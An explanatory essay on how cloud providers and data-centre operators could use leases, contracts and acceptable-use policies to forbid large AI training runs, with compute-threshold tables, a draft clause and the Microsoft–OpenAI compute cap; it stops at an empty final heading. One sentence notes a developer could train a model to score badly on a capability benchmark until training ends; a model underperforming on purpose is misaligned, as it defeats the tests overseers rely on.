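# What cloud providers and data-centre operators can forbid by contract and property law

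## Who controls the machines, and what gives them the right to forbid a use

A data centre is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Developers of the largest AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, and many rent at least part of what they need, whether land, a building, chips or time on chips. People who rent out property usually attach conditions to its use. For example, a landlord can let a shop on terms that rule out a restaurant, and a car-hire firm can forbid racing. The same law might allow the owners of data centres to forbid certain computing, such as training an AI model above a set size. Such a private term in a contract, lease or land title is called a *use restriction*. An *operator* here means anyone who supplies the place or the machines, including a landlord, a company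 that rents out room for other people's servers, or a cloud provider.

### The computing in question

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* is the computation that sets the weights. The developer feeds in data, measures the model's error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip) it takes.

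Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, an entry in that research group's directory of data centres, puts the capacity of one Texas site at 5×10^20 operations per second in a coarse 8-bit number format. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole site for a little over two days at that rated speed, or about a week at a third of it. The same chips could answer chatbot queries the following week. CoreWeave, the cloud company that owns them, makes this a selling point, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes its infrastructure as "fungible" between training and inference. An inspector who walked through the building would therefore learn very little about whether a forbidden run was under way, so a ban on large training has to apply to what a customer does with the machines.

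### From the ground to the model

The land, building and chips used to train a model may each have a different owner, as they do at the Denton site. The City of Denton owns the land and leases 78.85 acres of it to Core Scientific, according to the American Public Power Association. Core Scientific owns the building, where it used to mine bitcoin. According to Baxtel's directory entry *Core Scientific*, it converted the mining halls for CoreWeave under a long-term colocation agreement. Under such an agreement, a customer rents space, power and cooling for machines it owns. CoreWeave installed its own chips and sells computing on them, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is the likely user. If so, three contracts connect the city to OpenAI, and OpenAI is a party only to the one with CoreWeave.

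The Stargate campus at Abilene, also in Texas, involves a different set of companies. Lancium finds the land and provides the power infrastructure, Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI equip them, according to Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. A $15 billion joint venture that Crusoe (2025) announced with two investment firms is funding the eight buildings. Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years and planned to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a press report that the technology writer Siegler quotes.

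The layers can also merge. OpenAI is itself the tenant of a 10-gigawatt campus, which it leased directly from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A developer that builds its own data centre on its own land has no outside operator to answer to at that site.

Setting those mergers aside, the typical position of each layer looks like this:

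| Layer | What it owns | What it can observe | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The ground, subject to any lease | Construction and traffic; electricity demand if it also runs the utility | Consent to more land or new building; power, if it supplies it |
| Building landlord | The building, often with its electrical and cooling plant | Total power draw, and whatever its rights of entry let it inspect | Expansion and renewal; power and cooling, if it runs the plant |
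| Colocation company | The fitted-out space and its supporting systems, or a lease of them | Each customer's power use, who enters, which network links exist | Electricity, connections, physical access |
| Cloud provider | The chips, or a lease of them, and the software that manages them | Which customer uses how many chips and for how long, plus basic performance data | One customer's access, remotely |
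| Developer | Its code, data and model weights | Everything about the run | The run |

Parties nearer the bottom of the table know more about the computing and can stop a particular use more precisely. A landowner who controls the power supply could cut power to the whole site but would struggle to tell what anyone was computing there. A meter would still register large training runs, which produce distinctive, sustained high power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The cloud provider is much better placed to know how the machines are being used. CoreWeave, for example, describes software that it and its customers use to schedule workloads and monitor performance across training and inference.

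Who runs a data centre from day to day matters as much as who owns it, because two landlords with the same title can differ greatly in their practical ability to cut the power. In colocation, the operator supplies power, cooling, security and connectivity while the customer keeps control of its equipment, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026). Lexis Practical Guidance's *Data Center Lease Considerations* explains that the tenant of a whole building may run the plant itself or hire a contractor, which is sometimes an affiliate of the landlord.

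Even a landowner who cannot see the servers can have leverage when the tenant needs something new. KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* (2024) reported that Core Scientific went back to Denton's council twice in 2024, as it moved from bitcoin to AI, to ask for more land and for a firm electricity supply in place of one it cut back when prices rose. The council agreed both times. A refusal would have obstructed the AI project even if no deed mentioned training. Landowners have this leverage only occasionally, because a tenant who already has enough land and power has no reason to come back and ask.

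### Where the right to forbid comes from

An operator doesn't need a special statute to impose a use restriction. It can rely on three old rules of private law.

The most basic legal ground for forbidding a use is the owner's *right to exclude*. An owner may keep other people off its land, and because it may refuse entry altogether, it may generally also allow entry on conditions. The US Supreme Court treated this right as one of the central parts of ownership in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). American courts protect movable goods, such as chips, somewhat less fully than land, and often require the owner to prove harm. A cloud provider seldom needs a court to exclude a user, because it can lock the user out of its machines itself.

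*Freedom of contract* also lets two parties agree to almost any lawful term, and a court will normally enforce it without asking whether it was wise. The term can forbid activity that is otherwise legal. For example, a cloud customer can promise never to run a training job above a certain size, even though no statute prohibits this, and breaking that promise is a breach of contract.

By default, a private business may also choose its customers. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), provided the business is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Other legal duties to deal also limit this freedom. Where no such limit applies, an operator may turn away a developer who will not accept its restrictions on use.

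An owner's right to exclude holds against everybody, including strangers who have never promised the owner anything, whereas a contract binds only those who made it. If the City of Denton wrote a ban on large training into its lease, the ban would bind Core Scientific. OpenAI would have promised the city nothing, so the ban would reach OpenAI in practice only if each contract in the chain repeated it. An owner can also give away the right to exclude for a time, as a landlord does by granting a lease.

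### Lease, licence and service contract

A *lease* gives the tenant possession, which means that for the agreed period the tenant may keep everyone out, including the landlord, except where the landlord has reserved a right to enter. A *licence* is permission to be somewhere, without possession. A *service contract* gives the customer a promise that the provider will do something, but no right in any object. Most cloud computing is provided under service contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* warns customers that many providers promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to make capacity available and keep broad rights to allocate it among customers; a customer on those terms has no claim to a particular chip.

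How easily an operator can stop a customer's computing depends on their agreement. A tenant in the United States is entitled to a court hearing and can raise defences before being evicted, a process that takes two to six months depending on the place, according to *The Devil Is In The Data Center Occupancy Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Quarles. A licence may end immediately on a default, if its wording allows. A cloud provider can stop the computing most easily, because it can revoke a customer's access remotely. It may owe damages if it does so wrongly, but the computing will already have stopped.

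The type of contract largely determines who has to wait for a court. A tenant under a lease can keep computing while the landlord goes to court, whereas a cloud customer loses access first and has to go to court to get it back. A run of 10^26 FLOP might take the Denton site about a week, so a tenant with that much hardware could finish several before an ordinary eviction was complete, unless the landlord won a faster court order.

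Operators can't reliably avoid granting a lease by calling the agreement a licence. In *Factors To Consider When Structuring Data Center Contracts*, Naughton, Smith and Mernin (2023) caution American readers that the words of the agreement as a whole determine what rights it grants, whatever the parties call it. English courts likewise look at the substance, and above all at whether the occupier has exclusive possession. Applying this test to data centres in *Colocation*, Bird & Bird say that a customer with servers in a shared room probably has a licence, whereas one with a private cage or room may hold a lease, whatever the document says. An English business tenant may then have a statutory right to renew on the same terms at a market rent, which would make it harder for the operator to introduce a ban at renewal. Bird & Bird add that providers rarely worry about this in practice.

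The developers most likely to train at a scale worth banning are also the most likely to hold the strongest rights in the building. According to Quarles, customers drawing roughly 300 kilowatts or more tend to have leases, and smaller ones licences. Naughton and colleagues think size no longer decides the form, because many customers now take entire buildings under services agreements. But they also find that large customers are more likely to demand exclusive possession and to limit the provider's access, both of which are marks of a lease.

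Many agreements now mix the forms. BCLP's *Structuring the Next Generation of Data Centre Tenant Agreements* (2026) describes a hybrid that is part property contract and part technology service agreement. Under such a hybrid, a landlord may have given up possession but still supply the electricity, which gives it leverage over the tenant. That leverage is limited, because a court may treat cutting off a tenant's power as an eviction.

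### Why an operator would want a ban

Operators make their money from customers who compute, so they probably wouldn't forbid much unless they had a motive that outweighed the revenue at stake. CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver at the end of 2025. Its customers generally sign multi-year *take-or-pay* contracts, under which they pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not, and CoreWeave borrows against those contracts to build.

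Fear of liability is the reason for forbidding a use that lawyers would think of first, but a recent ruling has weakened part of it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that an internet provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it induced it or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). That probably offers some reassurance to an operator worried about pirated training data. Landlords have further protection because the tenant usually remains responsible for its own servers and AI models, according to BCLP. Neither point does much to clarify an operator's liability if a model trained on its premises contributed to a serious accident, and an operator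 might see a ban as an easy precaution against that risk.

Reputation and electricity both mattered at Denton. Brian Beck, a council member, welcomed the end of bitcoin mining partly because it removed crypto's "problematic associations", KERA News reported. His judgement of a lawful kind of computing happened to favour AI, but another council could object to AI on the same grounds. The move to firm power was also expected to raise Denton's share of the emergency cuts ordered by the Texas grid operator from 0.5 to 1 per cent. An operator worried about this would more naturally cap megawatts than forbid training, though a low enough cap limits training too.

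A less public-spirited motive for forbidding a use is competition. A cloud provider that trains its own models could gain by keeping a rival's training off its machines. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still holds roughly 27 per cent of it, yet the two increasingly develop AI separately, even as Microsoft takes over two new buildings beside OpenAI's at Abilene (Associated Press, *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion*, WTOP News, 2026). An operator might instead believe that some training is too dangerous to host. A ban adopted for either reason could have the same wording, so outsiders may be unable to tell the motive from the text.

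Researchers on AI governance became interested in operators because of safety. Frontier developers, the companies training at or near the largest scale, depend on a fairly small number of suppliers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using those suppliers as intermediaries between governments and developers. The paper had public rules in mind, and the American executive order it took as a case study ended in January 2025, but the suppliers' abilities don't depend on that order. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a provider that can enforce a state export control could also supply monitoring and sanctions for a jointly governed pool of computing. By the same reasoning, it could enforce a rule of its own. It remains uncertain whether an operator can, without a new statute, write such a ban clearly enough for a court to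 apply, detect a breach while it still matters, and make the customer stop.

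## Defining the computing that is to be forbidden

A contract that forbids "large-scale AI training" needs to define it with a test that somebody can apply, ideally before the run has finished. Without one, the customer could argue that its run wasn't large or wasn't training, and a court may decline to enforce a promise whose meaning it cannot determine. The test could be based on the total FLOP of the training run, the chip-hours the customer uses (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour), the size of the connected cluster of chips, the purpose of the work, or the capability of the resulting model.

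None of these tests covers every way of making a model more capable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts score. Producing the attempts is the same computation as inference, although it is part of training. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. With fine-tuning, most of the computing may have happened before the customer's contract began. Inference at scale changes no weights, but a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer.

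| Test | Who can measure it | Likely dispute | What it wrongly covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | The developer; the cloud provider can estimate | Which operations count | Small fine-tuning jobs on a model already at the cap | Distillation, if the larger model's training doesn't count; inference at scale |
| Chip-hours | The cloud provider, from its billing records | How to compare different chips | Inference at scale | Distillation; runs on faster chips |
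| Cluster size | The cloud provider; a colocation company in part | Which machines are connected | Big clusters that only do inference | Slow runs on smaller clusters; reinforcement learning spread over several sites |
| Purpose | The developer | Whether a job is training | Trivial fine-tuning | Inference at scale |
| Capability | Whoever tests the model | Which test, and who marks it | Harmless models that score well | Dangerous skills outside the test; any run too early to test |

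### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly defined thresholds by total operations. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number. An operator can copy any of these definitions into a contract, but a ban would be harsher than these laws. It would require a developer to stop training at the threshold, whereas California's law requires the developer to publish documents and report serious incidents.

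The statutes are at least as useful for their rules on what to count. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The recitals to the EU Act add the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody other than the original developer who fine-tunes a model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

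The choice between a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26 matters a great deal. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5×10^26. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts current frontier models above 10^26, according to Developments Today's *A prominent AI executive is making the case against the slowdown thesis*. These figures are rough because developers seldom publish the actual ones. If they are about right, a ban at 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, now several generations old, while a ban at 10^26 would cover today's leading models but leave considerable room for smaller ones.

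Either number will become outdated. Suleyman says that the computing in a leading training run has grown about a trillionfold since 2010. The European Commission has the power to change its threshold, and California's Act requires a yearly review of its definitions. A contract that refers to a statute "as amended" would follow those changes, but it would also let a legislature change a private agreement. A contract that copies today's text is more predictable, but in a 15-year lease like Oracle's at Abilene, it might eventually forbid computing that has become routine.

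The developer is best placed to calculate the total. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a single weight) for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. The operator usually knows neither figure, so it has to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The two methods can give different totals even if everyone is honest, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which can add about a third to the work the chips do. The same run might then come to 10^26 FLOP by the developer's formula and 1.3×10^26 by the operator's count. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. That is tolerable for a reporting duty, but in a ban it would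 leave a wide range of totals for which neither side could be sure of a breach, so the contract should name one method.

A more basic objection is that FLOP measures the computing used to train a model, while the operator presumably cares about what the model can do. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had trained a model better than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. This is an executive's claim about his own product, and nobody outside Microsoft has verified it. But if it is even roughly true, a cap set just below the OpenAI model's total FLOP would have forbidden that model while allowing Microsoft's better one.

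### From operations to chip-hours

Cloud providers commonly bill for chips by time, so their invoices already record chip-hours. Converting a FLOP threshold into chip-hours requires the chip's rated speed and its *utilisation*, the share of that speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation:

- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
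- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 100,000 chips × 694 hours = about 69 million chip-hours

With twice as many chips the run would take half as long, and the chip-hours would stay the same. They do change with utilisation and with the chip. Nvidia's chips went from 312 to 2,250 teraflops (trillions of FLOP per second) in six years, according to aitoolsjp's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a brief summary of an essay by Suleyman. Using those two speeds alongside the one in the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes this many chip-hours:

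| Rated speed of one chip (FLOP per second) | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12×10^14 | 297 million | 223 million | 178 million |
| 10^15 | 93 million | 69 million | 56 million |
| 2.25×10^15 | 41 million | 31 million | 25 million |

If an operator set a contractual limit of 69 million chip-hours and later installed the fastest chips in the table, the limit would permit a run of 2.25×10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation, or 2.8×10^26 at 50 per cent. The operator could fix this by weighting each chip-hour by the speed of the chip. It would then have to specify in the contract which speed to use, because manufacturers typically rate a chip about twice as fast for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones.

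Chip-hours also don't distinguish training from other computing. A company that rented about 7,900 chips around the clock would use 69 million chip-hours in a year, even if it only answered customers' queries. A cap in chip-hours is therefore better as a trigger for questions than as the definition of a breach. A customer that exceeded the cap might have to explain what it is doing.

### Cluster size, purpose and capability

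An operator can apply a limit on cluster size before any training starts. A contract could still borrow the definition in the lapsed US executive order of 2023, which covered machines in a single data centre, joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the example reach exactly that figure. But this kind of limit only restricts speed, so a customer could use 50,000 of the same chips and finish the same run in 58 days. Reinforcement learning is even easier to fit under the limit, because the machines that produce the model's attempts need not be as tightly connected as those that adjust the weights.

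A definition by purpose might forbid "training or fine-tuning an AI model". This is easy to read, but it would cover a hospital adjusting a small model to sort its letters as well as a frontier developer. Adding a size threshold would make it more sensible. Every training-FLOP threshold already contains a purpose test, because it counts only the operations that go into training, so somebody has to separate the customer's training from its other work.

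That sorting may be hard for anyone but the developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic pools its computing for every kind of work and hasn't published how it divides that pool among training, research and paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Even investors reading the stock-market filing can't tell how much of that was training as a ban would define it. A developer accused of a breach would also have an incentive to describe borderline work as research or internal use.

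A capability test comes closest to what a safety-minded operator wants to prevent, and it applies equally to a distilled model and to one trained from scratch. But a model can't be tested before it exists, so the operator might host most of the training run before a partly trained version showed the forbidden capability. The parties would also need to agree on the test, and the history of one famous clause suggests that this would be difficult.

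Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by determining that OpenAI had built such a system. In 2023 the companies added the term "Sufficient AGI", for a system capable of earning the maximum profits due to OpenAI's investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects reporting that puts those profits at about $100 billion in total. Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether a system was capable of earning them.

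Microsoft and OpenAI still disagreed about AGI after defining it in financial terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* says that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested AGI was within sight, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype. Nadella's preferred test was global economic growth of 10 per cent a year. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, but they abandoned the clause six months later. An operator could do better with a narrower test, such as a set score on a named benchmark administered by a named outsider. However, the test would cover only the skills in the benchmark, and a developer could train the model to do badly on it until the training run was over.

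### Runs that use more than one supplier

Total training FLOP, with a fixed method of counting, seems to be the least bad choice for the ban itself. But a customer can evade a cap that counts only the training done on one provider's machines. Suppose three cloud providers each forbid a customer to use more than 10^26 FLOP for training on their own machines. The customer trains a model on the first provider's chips until it has almost reached the cap, copies the weights to the second, continues there, and finishes at the third. The model has had almost 3×10^26 FLOP of training, and the customer has complied with all three contracts. With ten providers the total would be almost 10^27. A customer could also evade a single provider's cap by opening accounts for three subsidiaries, or by describing one long run as three short ones.

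To prevent this, the cap has to apply to the model, with a count that includes computing done elsewhere and by related companies. A short clause might read:

> (1) Customer shall not use the Services for training that takes a model's Total Training Compute above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or that adds to a total already above that number. (2) "Total Training Compute" means all operations that Customer, its Affiliates and anyone acting with them perform in training the model and in every Linked Run, on their own or any supplier's machines. (3) A run is a "Linked Run" if it produced weights from which the model's training starts, exchanged weights or updates with the model's training, or generated data for it. Training includes fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. (4) "Affiliate" means an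 entity that controls Customer, is controlled by Customer, or has the same controlling owner as Customer. (5) If records do not establish the number of operations, the parties shall calculate it as chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's rated operations per second in the number format used × 40 per cent, unless Customer proves a different utilisation.

Paragraph 2 counts only computing done by the customer and its associates. If a university fine-tunes a model published by an unconnected developer, the computing used to train the original doesn't count towards the university's total, however large it was. The drawback is that one developer could train a model to just under the cap and sell it to an unconnected buyer, whose count would start at zero. The phrase "acting together" covers joint projects between companies that don't control each other. Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI, for example,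 might well fall short of control.

For distillation, the clause counts the computing used to generate the larger model's outputs but not the computing used to train the larger model. Counting that training would forbid every small model distilled from a model above the cap, including those too weak to cause concern, but leaving it out allows some strong ones. The second half of paragraph 1 also prevents a developer whose model is over the cap from fine-tuning it on the operator's machines, even to fix a security flaw. An allowance of, say, 10^24 operations per model per year would solve this, as long as it applied to the year's total and not to each job.

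The operator can measure only the part of the total that runs on its own machines and relies on the customer to declare the rest. The clause therefore makes a split run a breach of contract but does not enable the operator to detect it.

### The cap on Microsoft

At least one large private contract has limited training by the amount of computing, though it bound the cloud provider and not its customer. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, they agreed that OpenAI would build AGI, while Microsoft would supply the chips and data centres and receive a licence to the models, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025). The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that the bar would last until 2030.

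The public learned of the compute cap only as it was ending. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that the agreement had also used a computing threshold to cap the size of the models Microsoft could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. Neither company has published the number, and the unit is unclear. Goldman and Kahn say the limit was in FLOPS, which they describe both as calculations per second and as a rough guide to the cumulative computing used in training. A per-second limit would restrict the size of Microsoft's cluster, whereas a cumulative limit would restrict the total computing in a training run, so a long run on a small cluster could comply with a per-second limit and still breach a cumulative one.

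The parties replaced this arrangement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. Compute thresholds still applied to its models, but only if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. The announcement gave no figure and described the thresholds only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", which could again mean either clusters or runs. Microsoft could therefore train at any scale with its own methods, and it had plenty of room even with OpenAI's. Suleyman had earlier spoken of playing "a very tight second" to OpenAI, with models three to six months behind. By November he was saying that Microsoft must "train frontier models of all scales" (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI*).

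In February 2026, OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the October terms still stood. On 27 April, the companies announced an amended agreement that made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive and kept it running through 2032. Microsoft's summary mentions neither AGI nor any compute threshold. It says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reported that the companies had scrapped the clause.

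It is unknown whether any threshold survived. The October thresholds applied until somebody declared AGI, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel to verify such a declaration or a duty to make one. This suggests that the thresholds were removed with the AGI clause, but they may remain in the unpublished text, perhaps with a new end date. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products, so any remaining thresholds probably matter less each year.

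Neither company presented the cap as a safety measure, and the reported bargaining was about money and supply. According to Suleyman, OpenAI wanted to buy computing from other providers, and Microsoft got the right to develop its own AI in return. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud set off the April talks. The cap is good evidence that two companies with excellent lawyers thought a compute limit definite enough to sign, but much weaker evidence that such a limit would hold up in a dispute, because no court is known to have ruled on it and the parties renegotiated once it became inconvenient.

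## Writing the ban into a cloud contract

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, treats customers as having accepted its Customer Agreement when they click "I Accept" or first use its services, whichever comes earlier. The agreement makes AWS's other policies part of the contract by naming them, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. One of those policies is the *acceptable use policy* (AUP), a list of forbidden uses.

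A provider could ban large training runs for every customer on standard terms by adding one line to its acceptable use policy (AUP). That line can have much less effect in the contracts that the largest customers negotiate for themselves.

### Choosing the document

Incorporation by reference works only if the contract clearly identifies the outside document. New York law, which governs CoreWeave's contracts, requires the contract to identify the document beyond reasonable doubt, and a web address is usually enough. The documents that make up a contract may contradict each other, so the contract normally ranks them in an *order of precedence*. AWS's Service Terms, which set extra rules for using its services, prevail over its Customer Agreement, which prevails over its AUP.

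This ranking could decide whether a ban works. The Customer Agreement reserves each side's right to develop products that compete with the other's. Suppose AWS added a line to its AUP forbidding customers to train models that compete with Amazon's. A customer could argue that the line conflicts with the Customer Agreement, which overrides the AUP. That argument would fail if AWS put the line in the Service Terms, which override the Customer Agreement. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, avoids the problem because its *Acceptable Use Policy* states that it overrides the main agreement.

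Standard terms also let the provider change the rules. AWS can modify the Customer Agreement or any policy by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the services. AWS's *What's Changed* lists two updates to the Customer Agreement within a fortnight in May and June 2026. Both included routine changes, such as to addresses and to the Amazon subsidiary that is the contracting party. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers without a negotiated contract, allow changes "without notice" and urge customers to check the page regularly.

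A CoreWeave customer might still resist a new ban because those terms describe the AUP as "effective at the time the Customer creates an Account". This could mean that the customer is bound only by the version posted on that day. It more likely means that the AUP starts to apply on that day, since CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* separately allows CoreWeave to modify it at any time by posting a revised version. But courts tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so CoreWeave would be safer fixing the wording before relying on it.

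### What the standard terms forbid now

The acceptable use policies of AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave do not limit the size of a training run. AWS's list of prohibited uses has six entries and has not changed since July 2021. It covers illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer security, and spam. Google's list has nine entries and applies to all its cloud services. It overlaps heavily with AWS's and adds, for example, tampering with Google's equipment.

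Google revises its acceptable use policy more often. It issued one version in July 2025 (Google, 2025), replaced it that October, and has since replaced the October version too. The current version extends the policy to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Google evidently updates the policy as AI changes, but it hasn't used these revisions to restrict training.

CoreWeave's list is longer and its general wording is broader. It forbids activities that would harm other people or "CoreWeave's operations or reputation". The policy is expressly not exhaustive, and CoreWeave may act against uses the text doesn't describe if it determines that they fall within the policy's scope. CoreWeave could argue that this allows it to stop a training run that had attracted bad publicity, but a court would probably read the words about reputation together with the examples beside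 them, which include Ponzi schemes and phishing. New York law also requires a party with contractual discretion not to use it arbitrarily or irrationally. Since CoreWeave sells computing for training, it would struggle to justify treating a run as abuse merely because of its size.

The existing terms are more useful to an operator that wants to limit how many chips a customer can use at once. The AWS Customer Agreement prohibits customers from using the services in a way intended to get round usage limits, and the AWS Service Terms require the information in a request for a higher limit to be accurate and complete. AWS could therefore set a low default limit on its fastest chips and ask anyone who wants more what they intend to train. A customer who lied would be in breach even though no AWS document mentions training size. Like any limit on cluster size, this wouldn't stop a training run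 that used fewer chips for longer.

### Two workloads that providers already restrict

AWS and CoreWeave both forbid cryptocurrency mining by name, even though it is lawful. AWS's Service Terms bar customers from mining and from letting their end users mine. Its acceptable use policy doesn't mention mining, so anyone looking for a workload ban has to read the rest of the contract. CoreWeave lists mining under "network abuse" and allows it only with explicit written permission.

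These clauses show that providers consider it normal to forbid a lawful use. They are weaker evidence that a training ban would be workable, because mining is easy to describe and is banned at any scale, so nobody has to count operations. A provider also loses little business by refusing miners if most of its customers want something else, whereas AI training is a large part of the business for a company like CoreWeave.

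CoreWeave's version may be the better template for a training ban because it allows exceptions. A clause could forbid runs above 10^26 FLOP without written permission, and the provider could decide on each run after asking about its purpose and safeguards. Customers would probably accept this more readily than an absolute ban, but they would have to trust the provider not to refuse permission for commercial reasons, and they would want a deadline for its answer.

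The other existing restriction concerns competing models. AWS's Bedrock service gives customers access to AI models from several developers, including Anthropic. The Anthropic terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". This restriction is aimed at distillation from Anthropic's model, Claude.

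A provider that wants to limit the scale of training on its machines can't simply borrow this wording, because the restriction comes with access to Claude and doesn't depend on how much computing a developer uses. A developer that rents bare chips from AWS and never uses Claude hasn't agreed to it, and could train a direct competitor at any scale. But distilling a tiny model from Claude's answers might put a developer in breach after a few hours of computing. "Competing" is also hard to define for a general-purpose model, since almost any AI tool does something that Claude does.

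### Customers who have customers

Many cloud customers resell computing or build services on it, so the provider needs its ban to reach people it may have no contract with. AWS's Customer Agreement does this by making the customer responsible for its end users' compliance and treating the customer as having done anything it permits, helps or enables someone else to do. A customer that learns of an end user's violation must suspend that user immediately.

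A training ban has little to do with most end users of an AI service, because they only run a finished model. The difficulty arises with companies that rent chips from a cloud provider and let their own customers train or fine-tune models on them. Such a company might have hundreds of customers, each running a job well below the cap, and be unable to tell that five of them were sharing the work on one large model. It would still be in breach of its contract with the provider. It would therefore want a matching promise from each customer, and a way to recover its losses if a customer broke that promise.

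Resale puts a reseller, and another contract, between the provider and the company doing the training. AWS's ordinary customers may not resell its services, so a reseller needs separate terms. Where CoreWeave authorises resale, its standard terms treat the reseller as the customer, so CoreWeave has a contract claim against the reseller but not necessarily against the company doing the training.

Google applies its cloud terms directly to customers who buy through an independent reseller. AWS's terms for UK public-sector buyers (AWS, 2026) likewise make certain clauses of its Customer Agreement apply between AWS and the buyer. Those clauses include AWS's right to modify the agreement, so a new restriction could bind the buyer without the reseller having to renegotiate.

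A provider without such terms could require its resellers to include a clause along these lines:

> Customer shall not give any other person access to the Services for training unless that person has agreed in writing to the training limit in this Agreement and to Provider's right to enforce it directly. Customer is liable to Provider for any breach of the limit by that person.

It is worth stating in the contract that a provider further up the chain can enforce the ban directly. English law has allowed a third party to enforce a contract term since 1999 if the contract expressly says so, and New York courts look for an intention to benefit the third party. The AWS Customer Agreement excludes third-party rights, with limited exceptions, so if a reseller copied its wording, the provider further up couldn't rely on it.

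### What Meta and OpenAI negotiated

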